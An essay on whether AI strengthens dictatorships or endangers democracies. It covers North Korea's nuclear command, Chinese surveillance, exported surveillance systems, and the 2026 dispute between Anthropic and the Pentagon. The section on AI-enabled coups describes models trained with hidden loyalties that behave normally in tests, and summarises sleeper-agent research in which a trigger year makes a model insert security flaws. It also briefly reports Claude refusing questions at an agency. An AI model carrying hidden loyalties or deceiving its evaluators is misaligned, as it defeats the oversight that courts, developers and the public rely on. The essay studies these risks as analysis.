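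Deterrence also has to work in both directions. If the leading country were much better at sabotage, it could disrupt its rival's project while protecting its own, and MAIM would help it win the race. The weaker side would then have to threaten physical attacks, but bombing a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would mean attacking a nuclear power on its own soil. The stronger side might not believe the threat, and carrying it out might start the war MAIM was supposed to prevent.

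The two governments clearly have the means to interfere with each other's AI, so MAIM is partly right as a description. It is much less convincing as a plan for keeping the peace, unless the governments also agree on what counts as a dangerous project and have some way to check.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects, offers little protection against North Korea. Hendrycks and colleagues say it works only if dangerous AI stays with "rational actors", and they want to keep chips away from rogue regimes. Kim seems rational enough to deter, but a model running on two servers in Pyongyang gives an attacker no large data centre to hit.

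Their remedy is to track chips as closely as enriched uranium. Each chip could estimate its location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down if it crossed a forbidden border. That might distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but a chip could be moved from the Chinese city of Dandong across the river to North Korea without its estimated location changing.

### Who can launch North Korea's nuclear weapons

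A more immediate danger, which doesn't require frontier AI, is that North Korea might let someone other than Kim, or possibly a machine, decide when to launch its nuclear weapons. It has a reason to do so because it fears that its enemies will kill Kim at the start of a war and it wants AI throughout its armed forces.

North Korea revised its constitution in 2026, and South Korea's Ministry of Unification reported the changes in May. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) compares the old and new wording. The previous text put the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, a post Kim holds, in command of all the armed forces without mentioning nuclear weapons. Under Article 89, he now explicitly commands the nuclear forces and "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to a state nuclear command organisation.

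The article doesn't say that Kim has delegated anything, and it doesn't mention field commanders or AI. At one point the institute's commentary says he "should" delegate, but its own translation says "may", which leaves the choice to him.

A North Korean law from 2022 is more alarming because it requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. "Automatically" could mean that a machine would launch the strike, or that officers would carry out an existing plan.

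The Institute for the Study of War infers that North Korea wants to make killing Kim pointless. South Korea openly plans precision strikes on the North's missile launchers and leadership, and if Kim alone could order retaliation, one successful strike might prevent it. North Korea is also spreading its weapons across more launchers and vehicles, some of which would probably lose contact with Pyongyang in a war. The institute thinks a force that can survive an attack might embolden Kim to provoke the South more often. It adds that nobody knows whether he would really give up control of the weapons.

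Kim has good reasons not to delegate the power to launch nuclear weapons. Kelly wrote *North Korea Has A Fog of Nuclear War Problem* in early 2026, before the amendments became public, when the law gave that power to Kim alone. North Korea had just displayed 50 new rocket launchers that it says can fire nuclear weapons on the battlefield. Kelly argues that such weapons are of little use unless local commanders can fire them without waiting for Kim. But those commanders might fire too early, gain political power or even sell a warhead. The new article allows Kim to delegate, but it doesn't show whether he trusts anyone enough to do so.

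Automation might appeal to a dictator who fears a coup, because a machine can't plot one. Vu, in *North Korea’s Risky Bet on Military AI* (2026), considers what would happen if North Korea trained AI-enabled nuclear weapons to retaliate by themselves after losing contact with the leadership. This is a warning about a possible system, and there is no public evidence that one exists. Vu also says that North Korea already delegates launch authority to field commanders, though the constitution's wording doesn't go that far.

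The hypothetical system could mistake a broken communications link for an attack on Kim, or a harmless object in the sky for a missile. North Korea has never fought a nuclear war, so it would have to train the AI on simulations, and small differences between a simulation and the real world can make such software fail.

Even rare errors add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a nuclear unit loses contact with Pyongyang for harmless reasons 20 times a year, and that the software misclassifies one in 1,000 of those losses as an attack. Over ten years, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be about 18%. The risk would be higher in a crisis, because communications would fail more often and there would be more warning signs for the software to misclassify.

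In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system signaled that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. A fully automatic system would have had nobody to make that judgment.

Sabotage would be especially risky against a country that had connected AI to its nuclear weapons. Vu warns that even a minor attack on North Korea's infrastructure could lead to nuclear war if Kim thought it was disabling his missiles. He might mistake an American cyberattack meant only to slow a North Korean AI project for an attack on those missiles.

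Better chip controls would do little to reduce this danger, because a crude automatic trigger could run on hardware North Korea already has. Vu wants any future arms control agreement with North Korea to ensure that AI never has sole authority to launch. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping set a precedent in November 2024 by agreeing that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Inspectors would struggle to check such a promise in North Korea, but Kim has his own reasons to keep it, since an automatic system could start a war he didn't want. South Korea and the United States could make that promise easier for him to keep by putting less emphasis on plans to kill him in the first hours of a war.

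## Does AI make dictatorships last longer?

No dictatorship has used modern AI long enough to show whether it helps regimes last. Chinese police began buying facial recognition in large quantities only in the 2010s, and a regime can look secure for forty years and then collapse in a month. Researchers have therefore measured things that should affect a regime's survival, such as how often people protest and how harshly governments repress them.

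### Facial recognition and protest in China

The most careful evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The paper uses a database of news reports to count 9,267 protests, public demands and threats of action in China between 2014 and 2020. It also identifies, among almost three million government contracts, 28,023 that police and other security agencies signed with facial-recognition companies.

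Unrest led the police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity usually varies, AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying facial recognition, they were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of recruits worked at desks.

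It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced later unrest. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protest. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used 18 weather measurements to predict unrest in each place. When people are protesting somewhere in China, local conditions such as rain or thunder affect whether people elsewhere protest too. The economists then checked whether weather that favoured protest had less effect where the police already owned more facial recognition.

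An extra standard deviation of police AI cut the effect of the weather on protests by about a quarter, so conditions that would normally have produced eight extra protests would have produced about six. Where police had built up both AI and cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras alone made no measurable difference. AI bought by bodies such as schools and hospitals also made no measurable difference, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects better-run cities.

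The estimate is imprecise, though, since the data fit anything from almost no effect to a cut of about half. The technology also wasn't assigned to cities at random. Fewer protests don't necessarily mean a longer-lived regime, because many Chinese protests are about unpaid wages or seized land and pose little threat to the Communist Party. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

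The companies also gained. In the two years after its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%, and about half of the ten were for commercial customers. Such companies were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract came from another public body. That is a large difference, because only about 1% of them exported at all.

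Repression seems to have helped the facial recognition industry advance, although Caplan expected a closed totalitarian state to fall behind in technology. Facial recognition may be a special case, because the police own some of the best training data, such as video from street cameras. Police video is much less useful for building a frontier language model.

Later work partly supports these findings. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street photographs and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras alone reduced protests only within about 200 metres, and some protests may have moved a few streets away. The researchers think facial recognition works by helping police find organisers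 before a crowd forms. Their city-level result is a correlation, with no equivalent of the weather test to support it.

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, noting that recorded dissent in China has kept rising as surveillance has grown. In 2022, anger at COVID lockdowns led to the "white paper" protests, in which people openly criticised the country's leaders. The rise in dissent doesn't contradict *AI-tocracy*, since AI could prevent some protests while demolished homes and polluted water provoke more, but it shows that surveillance has limits. The government dropped most of its lockdown rules within weeks of the protests, so it seems to have relied on concessions as well as surveillance.

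### Xinjiang

The harshest known use of these systems is in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of China's Uyghurs live. The surveillance network there also gives people AI-generated risk scores, according to Carrozza and colleagues. Chinese government documents leaked in 2019 show that in one week of June 2017, the region's policing platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and detained another 706 on criminal charges.

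A system that looks for rare behaviour in a large population will mostly flag the wrong people, even if it is very accurate. Suppose one person in 1,000 is secretly organising against the government, and software classifies 99% of people correctly. In a population of 20 million, it would flag 19,800 organisers and 199,800 other people, so 91% of those on the list would be innocent. The list would be almost useless to police who had to prove their cases in court. A government willing to lock up everyone on it can tolerate the errors, though it may make enemies of the prisoners' families.

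Repression in Xinjiang also required many people. The regional government advertised about 90,000 security jobs in one year and sent more than a million officials to visit or stay with Muslim families. AI helped direct these people but didn't replace them. The party was in no danger of losing control of Xinjiang, so the case is much better evidence that AI can increase the scale of repression than that it can save a regime.

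### North Korea's cameras, cards and phones

One family has ruled North Korea since the 1940s with hardly any help from computers. Some estimates suggest that one in 20 North Koreans, or about 1.3 million people, are part of the surveillance network. They include secret police, workplace managers and the heads of neighbourhood units, who may notice when someone turns off the lights later than usual.

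In *Digital Surveillance in North Korea*, a Stimson Center report, Williams and Slavney (2024) describe what the state has been adding to this network. They studied North Korean media and technical journals, interviewed 40 escapees and surveyed 100 people still living in the country. These people were not a random sample, which would be impossible to get there.

North Koreans must give fingerprints and be photographed to renew an identity card, so the state has the data it needs for a biometric database of everyone. State media show cameras in most big-city classrooms, and head teachers can zoom in on a single pupil. Traffic cameras appeared in Pyongyang around 2016 and have since spread to other cities. The main airport uses facial recognition, and the northern border has new video networks. Officers stop people in the street to search their phones for forbidden subjects and even South Korean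 slang. Payment apps, which people like for their convenience, give the state a record of what their users buy.

The most important change may be that the cameras also record the police, which could make it harder for officers to take bribes. North Koreans caught trading illegally or watching foreign films can often bribe their way out, and losing that option would remove one of the few freedoms they have. Less bribery might also weaken the regime a little, because bribes supplement the pay of officials whom the state can't properly support.

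The main obstacle is the unreliability of the electricity supply rather than the total amount. People who had lived in the countryside told Williams and Slavney about months without power, and even Pyongyang had it for only a few hours a day. But 100,000 cameras using 10 watts each would need only one megawatt, less than 0.04% of the country's average output. The state could therefore put cameras with batteries or solar panels in the places it cares about most, long before it could provide reliable power to every village.

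Williams and Slavney also doubt that the state can yet make full use of the data it collects. Better AI could change this fairly cheaply. Suppose North Koreans have six million mobile phones and the state records ten minutes of calls a day on each, which adds up to a million hours. If one H100 chip transcribes speech 200 times faster than people talk, it can transcribe 4,800 hours of calls a day, so about 210 chips, costing roughly $6.5 million, could transcribe everything. North Korea could probably smuggle in a few dozen modern chips, enough to cover perhaps a fifth of the calls. Software would then have to pick out the suspicious calls, even though people have learned to be careful about what they say on the phone.

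Challenges to the Kim family's authority are already almost unheard of, so digital surveillance can't reduce them much further. Its clearest effect so far is on the small spaces where people trade, complain and watch foreign television. Those spaces could matter a great deal if the regime ever weakened.

### Countries that bought Chinese systems

If surveillance technology keeps dictators in power, countries that import it should become more repressive or less likely to democratise. In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, Carter and Carter (2025) tested whether they become more repressive, using 153 projects that the Chinese company Huawei carried out in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. They used countries without Huawei projects to estimate what would have happened in each recipient country without them.

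| Type of repression | Increase in autocracies, ten years after a Huawei project |
|---|---|
| Internet shutdowns | About 35% |
| Internet filtering | Nearly 25% |
| Monitoring of social media | Nearly 20% |
| Arrests for online content | About 11% |

The percentages are shares of the gap between the average autocracy and the average democracy. Carter and Carter found no clear effect in democracies. When Costa Rica's president set up a unit that gathered confidential personal data, prosecutors raided his offices and he closed the unit.

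Most of these projects supplied ordinary telecommunications equipment, so the study isn't purely about AI. It also relies on experts' ratings of repression and doesn't show whether the regimes lasted longer. Two African cases had different outcomes. Huawei engineers helped Ugandan police spy on the phone of opposition leader Bobi Wine, who then lost the 2021 election to President Museveni. Zambia's security forces used Huawei technology to track and arrest journalists, but President Lungu lost an election that same year and left office.

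Beraja, Kao and colleagues, who also wrote *AI-tocracy*, looked more directly at regime survival in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025). They collected data on 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021, of which China made 250 and the United States 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. Of the 21 that bought the most in such years, one later became a secure democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought the least.

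That gap is striking, but it rests on only six new democracies. If the purchases made no difference, heavy buyers would still account for at most one of the six about 11% of the time by chance. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because a ruler determined to stay in power may buy cameras, buy weapons and rig elections all at once. Elections also seemed to get worse in countries that bought American systems during unrest, although that result is less certain.

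Earlier research was more reassuring. Gagliardone (2020) found that African countries that received more Chinese finance for their information networks had not become more authoritarian. This is compatible with Carter and Carter's result, since a government can censor the internet more without changing its political system. More recently, researchers studying city surveillance in 11 African countries found Chinese equipment in all of them. The South China Morning Post reported that governments often used it against opponents and activists.

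Carrozza and colleagues think the greatest danger is in countries that are only partly democratic. China spent decades building local committees and informants before it added AI, but an elected leader who wants to become a dictator can now buy much of the equipment ready-made. If Carrozza and colleagues are right, AI may do more to create dictatorships than to prolong existing ones.

### How AI could mislead a dictator

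Democratic governments learn what people think from elections, newspapers and opinion polls. A dictator who has suppressed or corrupted these sources may hope AI can replace them. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that this could go badly wrong. According to MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*, they think AI can undermine autocracies by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies".

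People who fear their government hide what they think, so a model trained on what they say and do in public learns how they behave when afraid. If 30% of the population opposes a rise in food prices but nine in ten of those people keep quiet, the model will detect only 3% opposition. If the ruler then raises prices and the police arrest the few who complain, everyone else becomes more careful, and the next model learns from even worse data. Democracies have biased models too, but people harmed by those models can complain publicly and sometimes get them changed.

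This is a bigger problem for some uses of AI than for others. A ruler deciding whether to raise food prices needs to know what people really think, but a police officer looking for a face in a crowd does not. Phones also record things that are hard to fake, such as where people go and whom they meet. AI could therefore help the police while misleading the ruler, and better policing may leave the ruler even less informed. As Beraja and colleagues mention, some scholars think Beijing learns from reports of local unrest what local officials would rather hide. If facial recognition prevents every protest in a city, Beijing loses that source of information.

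*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a paper from the University of Chicago, presents a mathematical model of how such errors build up. Repression makes a dictator safer for now but gives them more to lose if they fall. They therefore choose subordinates for loyalty over competence, and make worse decisions as a result. The model is about repression in general, but AI that made repression easier could have the same effect.

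Nobody has yet shown that AI caused a dictator to make a serious mistake. The argument about misleading data is plausible, but it has much less quantitative evidence than the claim that facial recognition reduces protest.

### When soldiers and police refuse

How much a dictator would gain from replacing soldiers and police with AI depends on how often soldiers and police have removed dictators from power. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008.

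| How the dictator fell | Number | Share | What obedient machines might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by regime insiders, including soldiers | 205 | 68% | Plotters would need control of the machines, not the support of troops |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% | Crowds could no longer win over the soldiers |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% | The ruler would have less reason to give way |
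| Assassination | 20 | 7% | Fewer armed people would get near the ruler |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% | Little, unless AI also improved the country's defences |

More than two thirds of these dictators were removed by their own side. The pattern has since changed, at least in some places. In Carter and Carter's figures, which apparently cover sub-Saharan Africa, coups and assassinations accounted for 70% of autocrats' departures between 1960 and 1989 but only 25% between 1990 and 2021. Elections, term limits, revolts and other popular pressure accounted for 68% in the later period. This shift helps explain why today's autocrats want technology for controlling crowds.

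Refusals also matter when the public rises up. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns against governments and occupying powers from 1900 to 2006, and found that members of the security forces changed sides in roughly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns. In the Philippines in 1986, troops refused to drive their tanks through the crowds protecting rebel officers in Manila, and Ferdinand Marcos fled within days.

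Dictatorships often survive when only a few soldiers refuse orders. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army cleared Tiananmen Square without him, and he went to prison. Bashar al-Assad survived years of desertions in Syria with Russian and Iranian help, then fell in December 2024 when most of his army stopped fighting.

Protesters won the other half of those successful campaigns without large defections. They could strike, refuse to pay taxes or persuade businesses and officials to abandon the government. Armed robots can't run a power station or collect the harvest, so a dictator who replaced only the army would still depend on the population. AI that did most of the work in the economy would end that dependence too.

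### From present systems to advanced AI

The systems in these studies recognise faces, filter websites and track phones. Almost all the measurements were made before chatbots became widely available in 2022, so they provide very little evidence about AI that can read and understand every message. None of the studies tested whether AI could detect disloyalty that people had never expressed. No government has replaced its army or police with machines.

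More capable AI could also free a dictator from having to choose between loyal subordinates and competent ones, provided the dictator could be sure who controlled it. That would be hard for a ruler who can't check the code and depends on engineers who can. A dozen people with the right passwords might be able to carry out a coup that would otherwise take several army divisions.

A dictator would also have to survive the switch from soldiers to machines. Generals who saw it happening would know that they were about to lose their power, and perhaps their lives. They would have the same reason to strike early as a state watching its rival grow stronger. A ruler could try to buy them off or replace their troops slowly, starting with the units closest to the palace. But the regime might still be less stable for several years, even if it became much harder to overthrow afterwards.

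## Would democracies use a lead well, and stay democratic?

Soldiers who refuse orders can save a democracy as well as bring down a dictator. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. One commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not done it. Within about three hours, 190 members had reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April.

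The case for a democratic lead assumes that a democracy would use its lead better than a dictatorship would and would still be a democracy years later.

The closest precedent for using a lead is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. The United States destroyed two Japanese cities almost as soon as it had the bomb. But it didn't attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building one, and when Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, President Truman sent food by air. This is evidence of restraint, though not very strong evidence, because the United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948 and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in reply. A country with a decisive lead in AI might have much less to fear from retaliation.

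People also disagree about what using a lead well would mean. Amodei would forbid democracies to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own people. He would allow much more against dictatorships, including using intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", as The Decoder reported. The Chinese government would surely call that aggression.

### Three ways to take over a democracy

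*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, April 2025) examines how a lead in AI could destroy the democracy that holds it. The paper describes three ways advanced AI could let someone seize power without many people's cooperation.

A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is loyal to him personally. In 1973 President Nixon wanted to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. His attorney general and deputy attorney general each refused and resigned before a third official agreed. The resignations caused an uproar that helped end Nixon's presidency. An AI trained only to obey would have dismissed the prosecutor at once, and people outside the government might never have heard about it. A leader could replace people with loyal AI even in a democracy, because each step can look legal and sensible. Presidents already have wide powers over how agencies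 do their work, and replacing clerks with software saves money.

A developer could instead build a hidden loyalty to a particular person or group into a model. The model would behave normally in tests and act on that loyalty only when it mattered, perhaps after the army had come to depend on it. Courts, legislatures and journalists couldn't object because they wouldn't know about the loyalty. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, they could pass it on.

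There is some evidence that this is technically possible. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. But responding to a simple trigger is far less complex than carrying out a conspiracy, and no one has shown that a model could plan a coup for its master and keep the plan secret.

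The last route is for a few people to have sole access to the strongest AI systems. They could set millions of copies to work on hacking, strategy and weapons design. A company can legally use its own models, so the police might have no reason to step in until it was too late.

Advocates of a democratic lead face an awkward problem if one national project has sole access to the most advanced AI. A project two years ahead of China may also be two years ahead of the AI available to every court, newspaper and rival company in its own country. Protecting model weights from North Korean hackers can make this worse, since the easiest way to prevent theft is to give very few people access to the weights.

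Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, and share the strongest capabilities among several institutions. Most of their scenarios require AI much more capable than today's. An American president who controlled every computer in Washington would still face 50 state governments and more than a million human soldiers. But AI could take over office work long before it could replace soldiers, so the danger from AI officials loyal to the president would probably come first.

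### Could a company seize power?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that companies might take power too. He mentions the East India Company, which ruled much of India for its shareholders. Around 1800 it had some 200,000 soldiers, more than the British army.

An AI company has no soldiers, and a government can arrest its executives and seize its data centres. To take power, a company would therefore need influence inside the state, either because the military's AI was secretly loyal to it or because the government could no longer function without its products.

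Amodei's answer is regulation and checks inside companies, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Such bodies are much weaker than a court. OpenAI's board had full legal authority when it fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after investors objected and nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

### How democratic is the United States now?

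V-Dem's main measure, the Liberal Democracy Index, runs from 0 to 1. It combines the quality of elections with the limits that courts, the legislature and individual rights place on the government. Nord and colleagues report that the United States fell from 20th to 51st place out of 179 countries in 2025.

| Measure | Before the decline | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democracy Index | 0.79 | 0.57 |
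| Limits set by the legislature | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Limits set by the courts | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Hungary took more than four years under Viktor Orbán, and Türkiye about a decade under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, to decline as far as the United States has under Donald Trump. The limits set by Congress have weakened most, while the courts have held up best. In 2025 Trump signed 225 executive orders, while Congress passed 49 laws, most on minor matters. He also fired independent inspectors general from at least 17 agencies. These are the institutions that would have to notice if a president were filling the government with loyal AI.

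The usual objection to V-Dem's method is that it relies on expert judgement. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at measures that need less judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic. V-Dem adjusts statistically for experts who score more strictly than others, but that can't fully correct for a shared change of mood. Many of the experts are academics, so the Trump administration's clashes with universities could also affect their ratings.

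V-Dem rates elections only in the years they take place, so the 2025 score for the United States still uses the 2024 vote, which Nord and colleagues consider free and fair. The direction of change is more credible than the exact score, since anyone can count dismissed inspectors or laws passed. The United States remains far more democratic than China, which is among the lowest-rated countries in the world.

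### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested how well American institutions can limit the military's use of AI. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

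The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it wanted to use Claude "for all lawful purposes", Common Dreams reported. He said the military would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. He also denied that the department had any interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that work without human involvement, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026).

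The department said it would not do the things the disputed rule prohibited, but a promise to obey the law rules out less than it seems to. It would not stop an AI from drawing up a profile of every citizen from data the government had legally bought.

Amodei refused the demand on 26 February. Over the next week, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. They also ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California lists these measures in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and calls the record behind them "slim".

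Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two different laws.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Result | Anthropic won | The department won, 2–1 |
| Must the supplier have bad motives? | Yes | No |
| What the department may do | Choose another supplier, but not punish Anthropic | Remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department |

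*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Lin's ruling distinguishes a customer who rejects a seller's terms from a government that punishes the seller for criticising it. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). But two of the three judges thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing military work. The third judge thought the law also required malicious intent (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026).

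The majority had some evidence for its view. The law firm Steptoe notes that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement during the dispute that private companies should have no part in operational decisions.

Anthropic has asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

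Each side raised a danger that Davidson and colleagues describe. Anthropic feared a government whose AI would carry out any order, while the department feared depending on AI that a private company could secretly change. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, so they were not a hidden loyalty, but a company that can train a model to refuse some orders could also train it to obey someone else.

The department doesn't seem to object to such limits in themselves. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its contracts with the department rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. If so, the government punished another company for demanding roughly the same limits it accepted from OpenAI. That makes the punishment look more like retaliation than a security measure,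 though the two companies' contracts may differ in who decides whether a use is allowed.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the day after Trump first moved against Anthropic, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran.

American forces were using Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help choose targets, and it helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame the Minab strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to a November 2026 Newsweek article. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played.

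A pace of a thousand targets in a day doesn't by itself show that AI displaced human judgement. It works out to one target every 86 seconds, but 50 officers working around the clock could give each target 72 minutes of one officer's time, and planners may have chosen many of the targets before the war. It is also unclear whether software proposed the school as a target or whether anyone looked at a recent picture of it.

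Militaries made this kind of mistake before they had modern AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency and its databases still listed the embassy at an old address. The CIA's director publicly explained the error to Congress that July. The Pentagon, however, had still not released its findings on Minab by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the AI, the people using it or the data both relied on caused the mistake. The delay is almost as worrying as the strike for anyone asking whether a democracy corrects its mistakes.

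### Who has pushed back

Most of what the public knows about Minab comes from journalists, and officials were willing to talk to them. Neither would be likely in North Korea. But press reports can't force the military to change how it chooses targets.

The courts have done more. A judge ruled against a sitting president in a dispute over military technology, and her ruling still stands. Her final judgment came six months after the first order against Anthropic. Meanwhile, in April, the appeals court refused to suspend the measure before it, citing "an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Courts often defer to governments in wartime, when governments are most likely to use AI in dangerous ways.

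Employees also have some power. In 2018 thousands of Google workers signed a letter against the company's part in Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the system used in Iran, and Google let the contract lapse. The Pentagon carried on with other companies, including Palantir. Common Dreams reported that in 2026 several Anthropic employees publicly supported Amodei's refusal. But such protests work because companies need their staff, and they may need them less as AI does more of the work. Amodei says AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies.

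California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to disclose more about safety. These laws are useful against careless companies, but a state can't control how the federal government uses AI in war or intelligence.

The elections of November 2026 were the most important test of American democracy. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, which suggests that elections, the part of that democracy V-Dem had not yet re-examined, still work. When Democrats take control in January 2027, they will be able to demand documents about Minab and about military AI contracts. But Trump can veto new laws, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

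### Amodei's safeguards

Each of the four limits on government AI that Amodei proposed in June 2026 goes beyond an existing American rule.

| Proposal | Nearest existing rule | The gap |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons answer to courts, legislatures and senior commanders | A Pentagon directive requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force | The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive |
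| No fully autonomous weapons at home | An 1878 law limits the use of soldiers as police | It has exceptions and doesn't cover the police themselves |
| No bulk purchase of citizens' data | Police generally need a warrant to demand phone location records | Agencies can buy similar data instead |
| People facing government action get AI as good as the government's | Defendants have a right to a lawyer in criminal cases | It doesn't extend to AI |

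None of the four appears to have become federal law by the end of November 2026. The proposal to close the data-broker gap has come closest. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate didn't take it up. OpenAI now also supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast.

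The ban on domestic use is the simplest of these ideas, because people would notice armed drones over an American city. Making weapons accountable is harder. Amodei suggests that judges or a legal review panel could hold an "off switch", or that developers could train the weapons to seek out and obey legitimate authority. Enemy hackers would target an off switch. A weapon trained to obey legitimate authority would have to identify that authority even during a coup, when people are fighting over who holds it. In December 2024, South Korea's president and parliament made conflicting claims to authority for several hours after he declared martial law.

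Amodei grants that democracies may need autonomous weapons against foreign enemies. But the same drones could be used at home, so much would depend on whether a president could redirect them with a software update.

### Can flawed democracies correct themselves?

Supporters of a democratic lead can accept nearly all of this. They reply that voters can correct a flawed democracy but not a dictatorship.

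Recent history supports the first half of that reply. Nord and colleagues list ten countries where democracy is recovering after a decline. In Poland, Brazil and Botswana, voters removed the governing party before democracy had broken down. In Mauritius, voters restored democracy in 2024 after it had broken down. But recovery can be partial or brief. Poland is still less democratic than it was in 2015, and Zambia recovered after its 2021 election but was an autocracy again by 2025. Worldwide, 44 countries are becoming less democratic, while 18 are becoming more democratic.

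The second half of the claim is too strong. The Gambia, Fiji and the Seychelles all recently moved from autocracy to democracy. But these are small countries, so their transitions are weak evidence about what could happen in China.

Advanced AI might also prevent a democracy that becomes a dictatorship from recovering. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a democracy with a lead in AI has a 1% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, and that a dictatorship has a 5% chance each year of becoming a democracy. In the long run, the country would be a dictatorship about a sixth of the time. If AI made dictatorship permanent, the country would have about a 40% chance of being a dictatorship after 50 years. Safeguards that cut the yearly risk to 0.2% would lower that chance to about 10%.

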